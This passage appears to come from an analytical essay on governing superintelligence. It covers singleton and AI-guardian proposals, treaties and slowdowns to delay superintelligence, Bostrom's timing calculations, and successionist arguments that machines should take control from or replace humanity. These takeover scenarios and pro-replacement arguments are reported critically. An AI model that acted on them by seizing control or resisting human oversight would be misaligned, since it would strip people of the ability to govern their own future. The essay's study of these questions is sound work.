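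Yudkowsky saw that people who could copy themselves might multiply until they were all poor. He suggested that anyone who created a new mind should have to give it a minimum endowment, perhaps enough computing power to run at full speed for as long as the universe lasted. Someone with enough for a million endowments could then double the number of her copies about 20 times, which would leave each with only the minimum. This avoids the problem Bostrom found with a guaranteed income for uploads, because nobody else has to support the new minds.

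Some people would want to stay human. Yudkowsky borrowed the word "pedestrians" for them, because they would be slow and exposed to the weather but would still have rights: "You can't just run them over." He thought it would be fair to leave them the Earth if they made up at least as large a fraction of humanity as Earth does of the solar system's mass. Counting the Sun, that fraction is about three millionths, or 18,000 people out of six billion. The machine would stay in the background on Earth too, to stop anyone from attacking others or creating a mind to torture.

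Of the proposals discussed so far, a single world authority gives ordinary people the fullest protection from competition. They would keep their planet without having to outperform anyone, vote for anything or rely on the goodwill of faster minds, but they would have to trust one machine completely.

Yudkowsky accepted this based on a comparison with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded minds live in many independent communities called polises. He asked what would happen if each new superintelligence could found a polis with its own rules.

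- **The eventual aggressor.** If attack is easier than defence, one of the founders will sooner or later be an aggressor, just as anyone who keeps turning over cards will reach the ace of spades. If 1% of founders were aggressors, there would be a 63% chance of at least one among the first 100 and a 99% chance among the first 500. The aggressor would take over everyone whom an existing superintelligence was not already defending.
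- **The sealed-off tyranny.** If defence is easier than attack, the aggressor can do little harm outside its own polis. But its rulers could create trillions of conscious victims and torture them, and nobody could break in to help.

The two reasons complement each other because one of them applies whichever side has the advantage. The first also applies directly to people who stay human, since they would be among the easiest to conquer. But it doesn't account for the possibility that established polises would join forces against a newcomer or protect the pedestrians. The second might lead someone to want a singleton even if nobody outside the tyranny were in danger, though it assumes that preventing such cruelty justifies supervising everyone else.

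Yudkowsky expected a friendly AI to choose the Sysop Scenario if the facts supported it, and didn't want programmers to impose it. He said the AI should choose independent civilisations instead if, for example, no single entity could be trusted with so much power. He doubted that this was the case, because he thought people abuse power as a result of their evolutionary history, which a machine would not share. That argument was reasonable for a mind designed from scratch, but it is less reassuring for today's leading AI systems, which learn from enormous quantities of human writing and could pick up human attitudes to power.

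### Whose wishes the machine would follow

A machine that controls everything could do enormous harm if its builders gave it slightly wrong goals. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, therefore proposed that such a machine should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his request without giving him what he wanted.

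The machine would make the same kind of correction for everyone at once, on much harder questions. It would act on people's corrected wishes where they agreed and leave the matter open where they conflicted or it couldn't predict them. If it found too little agreement overall, it would shut itself down. Yudkowsky meant this process only as a starting point. People might, after correction, want a different machine, a constitution, or no machine at all.

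He refused to add a bill of rights, because programmers who wrote one would be imposing their own morality on the whole species. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He admitted that without a bill of rights, if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after the corrections, they might vote to exclude the other 20% from any further say. His main safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

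Coherent Extrapolated Volition leaves people who stay human less secure than the Sysop Scenario did. In the Sysop Scenario they could at least expect an equal share and probably a planet. Now they would get whatever most of humanity would want after growing wiser, and Yudkowsky mentioned compulsory uploading as something a future civilisation might accept. He would presumably say that we can't rule this out without claiming to be wiser than everyone else. A person who values her human life may reasonably want a stronger guarantee.

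### A temporary guardian

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested a more modest machine in a 2012 paper on whether humanity should build a "global AI Nanny". It would be somewhat, but not vastly, more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems around the world and control of a large force of robots. Its tasks would be to abolish disease, involuntary death and material scarcity, and to stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

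The Nanny's main purpose is to buy time, whereas Alexander's Gardener would rule permanently and would need to understand human values fully from the start. Yudkowsky came to imagine something between the two. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he describes a beneficial superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, and vanish once nobody needed it.

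A time limit is attractive because people could live with some mistakes for 200 years that they couldn't live with forever. But the limit works only if the machine gives up power when the time comes. Its builders would have to give it stable goals, make sure it interpreted them sensibly, and trust it with overwhelming force. These are most of the problems that make a full superintelligence dangerous, although the Nanny's limited intelligence might make them easier to solve. The plan also ends by handing power to a stronger machine, so people would need to know by then how to build one that protects them.

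### Tyranny and stagnation

Bostrom conceded in his conclusion that a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase others, including the risk of an oppressive regime becoming "global and permanent". This danger follows from his definition of a singleton, because a power that can prevent every threat to its own supremacy can also prevent every attempt to reform or replace it.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian governments fell partly because they had rivals. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and people in the Soviet bloc could see that life was better in the West. Dictators also die, and their successors may have different ideas, as Gorbachev did. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and technology that extended life could remove the problem of succession. Caplan's personal guess was that there is a 5% chance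 that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His account of why such governments fell is convincing, and a machine that never aged would be even harder to outlast than a long-lived dictator.

Bostrom answered that a singleton could be minimal, enforcing a few basic laws and otherwise hardly affecting anyone's life. Some singletons might well be like that, but no outside power could make one stay that way. The restraint would have to come from its constitution, its officials or its programming, and a mistake in any of them could be impossible to correct.

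Hanson has argued along similar lines that a world government could lead a whole civilisation to destroy itself. Suppose that any government has a 0.1% chance each year of making a fatal mistake. A single world government would then have a 63% chance of making one within a thousand years. For ten independent blocs with the same annual risk, the chance that all ten would fail in that time would be about 1%. The calculation assumes that one bloc's failure doesn't bring down the others, but a plague, a war or Yudkowsky's aggressor could do that. The safer arrangement therefore depends on whether the worst mistakes spread between blocs.

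Mistakes can also be missed opportunities. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage, so he went to Spain. Under a single European ruler, one refusal might have been final. Bostrom argued that a singleton would not have to forbid novelty, since it could let people experiment and step in if something turned out badly. That is plausible when experiments develop slowly. But if a new kind of mind could spread within days, a cautious singleton might ban it in advance, and with no other country to try it, nobody would learn whether the ban had been necessary.

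Expansion into space would strengthen this temptation. Bostrom asked how a singleton could enforce its laws on colonies that might be thousands of light years away. He proposed sending out only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and requiring them to pass that desire on to their descendants. The singleton could put off large-scale colonisation until it knew how to guarantee this. This arrangement would preserve the laws but also give the founders' views lasting influence over almost everyone who ever lived.

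### Who would build it, and with whose consent

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that Yudkowsky had left out politics. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AI systems and give them the aims of profit and political or military power. Individual researchers' good intentions would count for little, because their employers could buy or seize their work. In his view, only a strong public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests, by getting governments to regulate AI through an agency that would monitor development and enforce the rules.

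Yudkowsky (2003) answered on a mailing list the next day that "there is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone skilled enough to give an AI chosen values could just as easily give it values that represented all of humanity, while anyone less skilled would fail to control it and would probably destroy the world by accident. People fighting over which values to give it were therefore, in his view, fighting over who got to commit suicide. He also doubted that officials could examine a design and tell whether it was safe.

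This reply leaves out the possibilities between perfect control and catastrophe. Companies today can't give an AI system exactly the values they choose, but they can train it well enough to serve their business. As Hibbard predicted, the most capable systems belong to large, wealthy organisations. He seems to have been right that control of AI is worth fighting over, at least until machines become much more powerful. Yudkowsky's doubt about inspection is still a serious problem for Hibbard's agency, which could not enforce a safety standard without some way to test whether systems meet it.

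Coherent Extrapolated Volition was partly an attempt to remove the reason for fighting. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were about to build a superintelligence. He couldn't persuade them to use his values, but they might agree to include everyone's, since they would want him to do the same in their place. He concluded that he should follow the same advice. This is a good argument for fairness, but it will persuade only people who already worry that they might be wrong.

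In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) called the new theory an improvement but said it still ignored politics. He expected the American government to take over any small group that came close to building such a machine. He cited the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and was threatened with prison if he publicised his work. The government withdrew its secrecy order after a public outcry, which suggests that political pressure can work even on matters of national security. Yudkowsky's safeguard would prevent one bad singleton by having the machine shut itself down if it found no agreement, but Hibbard pointed out that nothing would then stop another group from building a less scrupulous machine.

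Hanson's distrust of central control went further. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2008 post, he said many people would see an attempt to create an AI that took over the world as "an act of war against them", however generous its makers' intentions. Yudkowsky replied that someone who cuts a pie into equal shares is morally different from someone who takes the whole pie. He is right, but most of the people with a claim to a share would never have agreed to let him decide the shares.

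The objection is also practical. Hanson noted that if the machine took two years to become dominant and the public noticed it after one, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". A group that relied on secrecy couldn't ask for anyone's consent, and a government that discovered the project might attack before learning whether the machine was friendly. A singleton that grew out of treaties would avoid this danger, but it would take much longer to build, and the faster-growing bloc in Bostrom's argument might not wait.

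## Delaying or forgoing superintelligence

If nobody built superintelligence, there would be no need for a world authority to restrain it or a tax to share out what it produced. Proposals to avoid or postpone it differ in how long they would last. Renunciation means never building it. A conditional ban would forbid it until certain conditions held, such as good evidence that it would be safe. A slowdown would delay its arrival by years.

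Renouncing superintelligence would protect people from being outcompeted by it for as long as everyone complied, but they would also give up any benefits it could have brought. How well a conditional ban protects people depends on its conditions. If safety were the only one, the ban would end once engineers could build an obedient machine, even though such a machine could still undercut human workers such as accountants. A slowdown would leave the competition in place but give people longer to prepare for it, including more years in which strikes still hurt employers and voters can still demand a pension or a share of the machines.

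### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for renunciation in *Wired* in April 2000. He had assumed that machines as capable as people were far off. Advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to make what Kurzweil and Moravec predicted possible. He was uncomfortable that his own work might help build humanity's replacement.

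Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. A single escaped replicator can become billions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large plants, but he feared that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies. He rejected emigrating to space because it would leave most people behind, and defensive shields because they would be about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He instead proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections to verify it and an ethical code for scientists, and he was encouraged by the United States' decision to give up biological weapons.

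Transhumanists replied within months. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), More called relinquishment unrealistic and complained that Joy had slighted people who had thought about these dangers for years. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil considered the technologies inevitable and wanted ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. He also asked whether we should tell cancer patients that we are cancelling research on their treatments because someone might misuse it.

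Kurzweil's question is a strong objection to Joy's proposal, which could have restricted much of medicine, but a much weaker one to a ban on one kind of machine. Joy also feared that knowledge alone would be enough to build dangerous technology, which does not fit today's AI well. The leading systems need huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so AI is easier to police than he expected, at least until better algorithms reduce the need for chips.

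### Bans with conditions

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, tries to identify which machines to ban. He defines AGI as a system with high autonomy (it acts independently), high generality (it handles a broad range of tasks) and high intelligence (it does cognitive tasks well). A chess program is intelligent but not general, while a chatbot that needs constant instructions may be intelligent and general but isn't autonomous. Aguirre argues that the danger comes from having all three at or above the level of the most capable people, because this combination makes humans so effective and would let a machine replace them outright.

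Aguirre would allow "Tool AI", which can be very powerful as long as it lacks the full combination. This would probably prevent machines from running companies or countries, but it wouldn't save most jobs. If one accountant supervising a tool can do the work of ten, the other nine still lose their jobs. Aguirre accepts that such tools would be highly disruptive.

He mainly proposes two hard caps on computation, one on training to limit how capable a system can become, and one on operation to limit how fast it can run. Governments would set both caps in law and require security features in chips, similar to those in modern phones. Developers would have to report how much computation they used. Those whose systems combined all three properties would also be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm the systems caused even if they had taken every care. Developers of more limited systems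 would get legal protection.

A fixed cap would weaken over time. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, after five years a developer could stay just under the cap and train a system that would have needed 243 times as much computation when the cap was set. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research on algorithms as well.

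Aguirre thinks humanity might one day choose to build more powerful and independent systems, but only after learning how to do so safely, and only by a deliberate common decision. In October 2025 his institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which expresses a similar view. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

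The requirement of public buy-in matters for protecting people from competition, because voters might reject a machine that would leave them with nothing to do, even if scientists agreed it was safe. But the Statement doesn't specify how anyone would measure consensus or buy-in, or who would enforce the prohibition.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes their proposal as a treaty with no end date, under which countries would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes, however, that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

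In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The restrictions would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risks, which they say include extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. They don't list unemployment, so people would still need other protection for their livelihoods once the restrictions ended.

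### A slowdown until 2040

The most detailed plan for a slowdown is *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario "Plan A" because they recommend it rather than predict it.

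Alexander, who contributed some of the text, describes a joint regulatory regime with China as the plan's linchpin in *Introducing Plan A*. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the order of events, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Every country declares its AI computing infrastructure. Alexander gives an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of the chips.
2. The whole world temporarily stops training new models, probably by allowing data centres only to run existing ones.
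3. After long negotiations, training resumes in licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter.
4. Companies publish their algorithms, and a consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use.
5. Each side keeps the ability to destroy the other's AI chips, an arrangement that the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

Publishing research reduces the incentive to race, because a company can't gain a lead from a discovery that its rivals can read about. Dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders, so no single one could take over. According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants companies to be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. But the untraced 1.5% of chips is a weakness. It would amount to 300,000 out of every 20 million, enough for a very large secret project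 if one government could gather them in one place.

A more basic difficulty is that if the deal collapsed, the race that followed could be much faster than one without a delay. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the computing power that would build up during the delay to dry wood waiting for a spark. A race that began in 2036 would start with far more chips than one that began in 2030. The paper adds that software would also build up, so a country that broke the deal could immediately use every algorithm that companies had published and the consortium had banned. The number of companies and countries able to start such a race would also grow every year.

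How much danger a failed deal adds depends on what would have happened without it. If an uncontrolled race was already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up through a failed deal adds little danger. But if a chip shortage would have kept progress gradual and the risk was only 10%, a failed deal could be much worse than no deal.

The plan relies on mutually assured compute destruction to deter cheating. A government that expected to lose its data centres as soon as it cheated would have little to gain from cheating. As with nuclear deterrence, this works only if each side believes the other would strike and neither mistakes an accident for a violation. Bombing the data centres would leave the published algorithms intact, so the danger would return whenever somebody rebuilt the centres.

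Even if the plan to delay superintelligence succeeded completely, most people would be outcompeted as workers, because machines don't have to be superintelligent to do most jobs. In the scenario described in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan relies on a "Citizen's Dividend" to support people who lose their jobs, which is similar to Moravec's pension and has the same weakness. The delay makes that weakness less dangerous, because people would still control the machines while they worked out how to keep the payments secure.

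The 2040 date is not fixed either, which makes the plan partly a conditional ban. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised, Kokotajlo said the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had learned to make superintelligence safe, and he doubted that anyone would learn in time.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't expect governments to follow their advice soon. In July 2026, Axios described their obstacles as a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China, and an American administration that had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety. Semafor found the plan compatible with economic growth but considered its picture of world leadership a fairy tale. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably won't listen.

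### The people who would die during a delay

Transhumanists have a serious moral objection to all these proposals. They regard ageing as a medical problem that a capable enough researcher could solve. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from disease and ageing. If superintelligence solved these problems, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 could lead to up to 620 million more deaths. Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to argue that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. On this view, governments that imposed the delay would be withholding a cure from people who could have lived for centuries.

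He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and building superintelligence to an operation. The operation might kill her, but she will die without it, and the question is whether to wait for a better surgeon. He rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

The 620 million figure is an upper limit, since new treatments would take time to develop and distribute. It is about 8% of everyone alive, so someone who counted only the lives of existing people should accept a ten-year delay if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by about eight percentage points. Anyone who thinks the danger is large and that ten years of research would substantially reduce it can accept the transhumanist premise and still favour delay.

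Bostrom reached a much stronger conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he also counted future people. He argued that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify delaying the settlement of the stars by more than ten million years. He calculated that each second of delay loses at least 100 trillion possible human lives, but because the galaxies will last for billions of years, a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of the time available, while extinction would waste all of it.

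### How long existing people should wait

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves future generations out and considers only people alive now. Suppose they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching it if the probability of disaster *x* satisfies

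(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But waiting may be better than either, because safety research reduces the risk over time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for different starting risks and rates of progress, including these:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
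| 20% | launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages are relative, so a risk of 50% that falls by 10% becomes 45% after a year. People should keep waiting as long as each further year improves their chances by more than it costs them in ordinary deaths. On Bostrom's assumptions, those two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

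x* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *k* is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). These values give a risk of about 19%. A starting risk of 50% falls to that level after 9.4 years, almost exactly the delay in Plan A. The calculation therefore implies that people should eventually accept nearly a one in five chance of extinction, but it doesn't show that they should always hurry.

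Under the same formula, the best date depends on how long a person has left to live. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left should wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

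The result also depends on assumptions about medicine and who benefits. Bostrom concedes that if doctors could soon slow ageing by 90% without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years. Aguirre expects Tool AI to revolutionise medicine, so they disagree partly about whether long life requires superintelligence. Bostrom's calculation also assumes that everyone shares in the benefits. If only one person in ten received the extra centuries and the rest still had 40 years, average life expectancy would be 176 years, and the 97% threshold would fall to 77%. The other nine would have no reason to take any risk. The case for hurrying therefore depends on the protections that a delay is supposed to give people time to arrange.

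Bostrom suspects that it is often best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause before releasing it, because researchers can learn most about safety from the actual system. In one of his scenarios with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. This plan makes sense if a laboratory can hold a superintelligence securely for that long, but developers have already failed to contain weaker systems. The laboratory would also have to resist using it before its rivals finished their own.

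He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might push research into secret or military projects, require oppressive surveillance, or become a permanent ban. Goertzel's AI Nanny, an AI system that would enforce a delay, carries much the same danger of oppression.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent. At 58, he fears AI will kill him before he turns 65. His description fits the parts of the paper that favour reaching AGI sooner, but not the cases in which Bostrom's figures support waiting a decade. Bostrom says the calculations don't imply any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Those interests would favour a much longer wait, according to his own 2003 argument.

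### Voluntary pledges and enforceable rules

A delay needs to be enforceable. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading laboratories carried on, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves and face no penalty under the agreement for changing them. The AI Futures Project doubts such restraint would survive a close race. It expects the leading company to have only a small lead and not to give it up voluntarily to reduce the risk of extinction.

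So far, AI laws mostly regulate how companies manage risk. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the European Commission can demand that a company withdraw a model from the market.

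That last power is the closest of these measures to an enforceable halt, but it covers only the European market, so a developer could keep using the model elsewhere. Neither law caps the computation that Aguirre wants to limit. A company that published its framework, reported its incidents and satisfied the Commission about the risks could build superintelligence without breaking either law.

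## Whether humans should give way to machine successors

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humans as the beings who steer the future or whose experiences matter in it. People who propose pensions, treaties and delays to protect humans assume that humans are worth the sacrifices these measures require, and successionists dispute that assumption.

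That definition covers two different views. A control successionist thinks that machines should make the decisions that shape the future, even if humans live on. An experiential successionist thinks that a universe with no humans or animals, where only machines had experiences, could be as good as ours or better. Yudkowsky's "pedestrians" would live on an Earth quietly policed by a superintelligence, so they would survive but no longer be in control. Someone could be content with that arrangement and still be appalled by the idea of the pedestrians dying out.

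Control successionism comes in degrees. Voters who let an incorruptible AI audit their ministers, and who can switch it off after the next election, have given up very little control. At the other extreme, machines pursuing their own goals would decide how the world develops and how each person lives. Some people are resigned to losing control but don't want it to happen, so they aren't successionists. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who thought that a benevolent AI would probably end up ruling everyone. He told her this was not his "preferred outcome", but he was more afraid that everyone would die.

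### Machines as our children

The best-known image of successionism comes from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which compares intelligent robots to grown children. Moravec expected people to benefit from the robots' work for a time. Eventually the robots would leave to seek their own fortunes, while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought little had to be lost, because the robots could remember almost everything about us. His proposed pension from birth would make humanity's retirement comfortable, but he didn't expect that retirement to last forever.

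The comparison of machine successors to children is imperfect, though it makes human extinction seem natural. Parents die of old age whether or not they have children, whereas a species has no fixed lifespan and could carry on alongside its machines. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher uses the same comparison to argue that creating such offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This is a reason to have artificial descendants in addition to human ones, not to replace them.

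Richard Sutton also describes AIs as our offspring. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a method by which machines learn from rewards. In September 2025 he gave Patel a four-step argument that AIs, or humans augmented with AI, will succeed us:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
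3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

All four steps are about what will happen, so even if they are true, they don't show that we should welcome it. Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming it. He ranks the change with the appearance of stars, planets and life as one of the four great stages of the universe. He argues that people will understand the minds they design and be able to change them, whereas they can have children without understanding how a child's intelligence works. He also considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", and warns against feeling entitled to a future that suits us because we were here first.

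The point about design doesn't fit the AI systems that companies build now. Engineers design the training process, but they don't fully understand the systems it produces. A new stage also isn't necessarily an improvement, because, as Bostrom pointed out, greater fitness does not imply greater worth. For example, few people think rats are worth more than the flightless birds they have wiped out on many islands.

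Patel agreed that succession was likely but not that our kinship with our successors should reassure us. The Nazis were human, he said, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. He also compared us to Russians in the 1900s, who had good reason to want change but should have asked what kind they would get. He suggested giving AIs sound values, such as honesty, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his four steps, which imply that succession will happen whether or not people want it.

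### Faggella and the worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future of life in our place. At a symposium he organised in September 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame much further and produce kinds of bliss we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the event.

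Most people think that a person matters for her own sake, and not only as a carrier of consciousness. Each person's consciousness is separate and ends when she dies, even if a machine somewhere has a richer one. Humans could also create conscious machines without giving way to them.

Faggella's term for what would make a successor worthy is "potentia", roughly the whole range of powers that life can develop to keep itself going. Critics of such measures object that maximizing them leads to bad results. Complexity is a popular candidate, but one standard definition, the length of the shortest program that could produce a thing, makes random noise as complex as anything can be. Maximizing entropy, a measure of disorder, would disperse everything into thin gas, and minimizing it would leave a frozen universe where nothing moves.

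Sympathetic readers reply that Faggella is asking what kind of process should govern the future, whether or not humans are in charge, rather than proposing a quantity to maximise. The question is reasonable, but asking it doesn't show that a process without humans would be better.

### Who holds these views

People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy attended Faggella's symposium. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be okay if humans didn't survive, since AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. A biologist preferred merging with AI, and expected only a select group to make the transition. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went there to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

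The symposium can't establish Vox's conclusion that successionism is "not a fringe view". Its guests came by invitation to discuss the idea, some did not call themselves successionists, and we can't infer from their presence how many of their colleagues agree. Faggella's remark to Carson suggests that he thinks his view is rare elsewhere.

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible, wrote that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan have associated themselves with the movement, though a person can want faster AI without wanting it to replace anybody. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that the author David A. Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". Despite its headline, the article claims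 only that some of them would be fairly comfortable with AI wiping out humankind. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas appeal partly because they relieve the discomfort of building something dangerous.

Musk's position is less clear. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers thought he meant that machines should replace us, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. The post suggests that humanity's job is to start something greater, but Musk didn't say what would happen to people afterwards.

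In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) also argues that the word "successionism" hides a second group of people, who reject replacement by newly built machines but want enhanced or uploaded humans to take over. The difference matters a great deal to someone who hopes to be uploaded, but much less to someone who wants to stay human, since either group might leave that person with nothing.

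### An argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 paper, gives a careful argument for experiential successionism. He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including the ability to feel joy, fall in love and write novels. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our faults, such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and bodies that wear out. With the points that other successionists make about numbers and control, the argument runs:

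1. What matters morally is the quality of minds and their lives, not their species or material.
2. Machine minds could live much better lives than humans, or live in far greater numbers on the same resources.
3. Keeping humans in existence, or in charge, would prevent much of this.
4. If we can greatly improve the future at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
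5. Therefore we have a strong moral reason to let machines replace us.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways of replacing humanity with machines, and he doesn't want to bar anyone from having children. He leaves open whether replacing ourselves would be a duty or merely the "good and decent" thing to do. Humanity could die out gradually by having fewer children. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and a population of eight billion would disappear in about 33 generations, or roughly 900 years.

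He accepts that some readers will find the conclusion absurd and treat the argument as proof that one of its assumptions is false, but they then have to say which one.

### Loyalty to our own kind

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk quarreled over the first premise in 2015. Page accused Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. The philosopher Peter Singer had popularized the word in arguments about animals. If pain is bad because of how it feels, then the same pain is equally bad in a pig and a person, and would be equally bad in a machine.

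Bostrom takes a middle position. He thinks it doesn't matter morally what a mind is made of, but it does matter whether the mind is conscious, which is why he feared the Mindless Outsourcers. Vox's article objects that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. That is true, but a conscious machine would also be someone, and it is hard to see why its happiness shouldn't matter.

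Even so, people may favour those close to them. A mother who rescues her own child from a fire before a stranger's doesn't believe the stranger's child matters less in itself. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who study us carefully and conclude that things would go better without us. He thought "Which side are you on?" was the right question to ask a human who agreed with them.

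Shiller compares this attachment to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. The comparison has some force, because people have often defended racial discrimination as loyalty. But discrimination is wrong largely because it excludes or exploits people who exist. If we decide not to build a machine, it never exists to be excluded or exploited. If conscious machines did exist, though, loyalty to humans would not excuse mistreating them.

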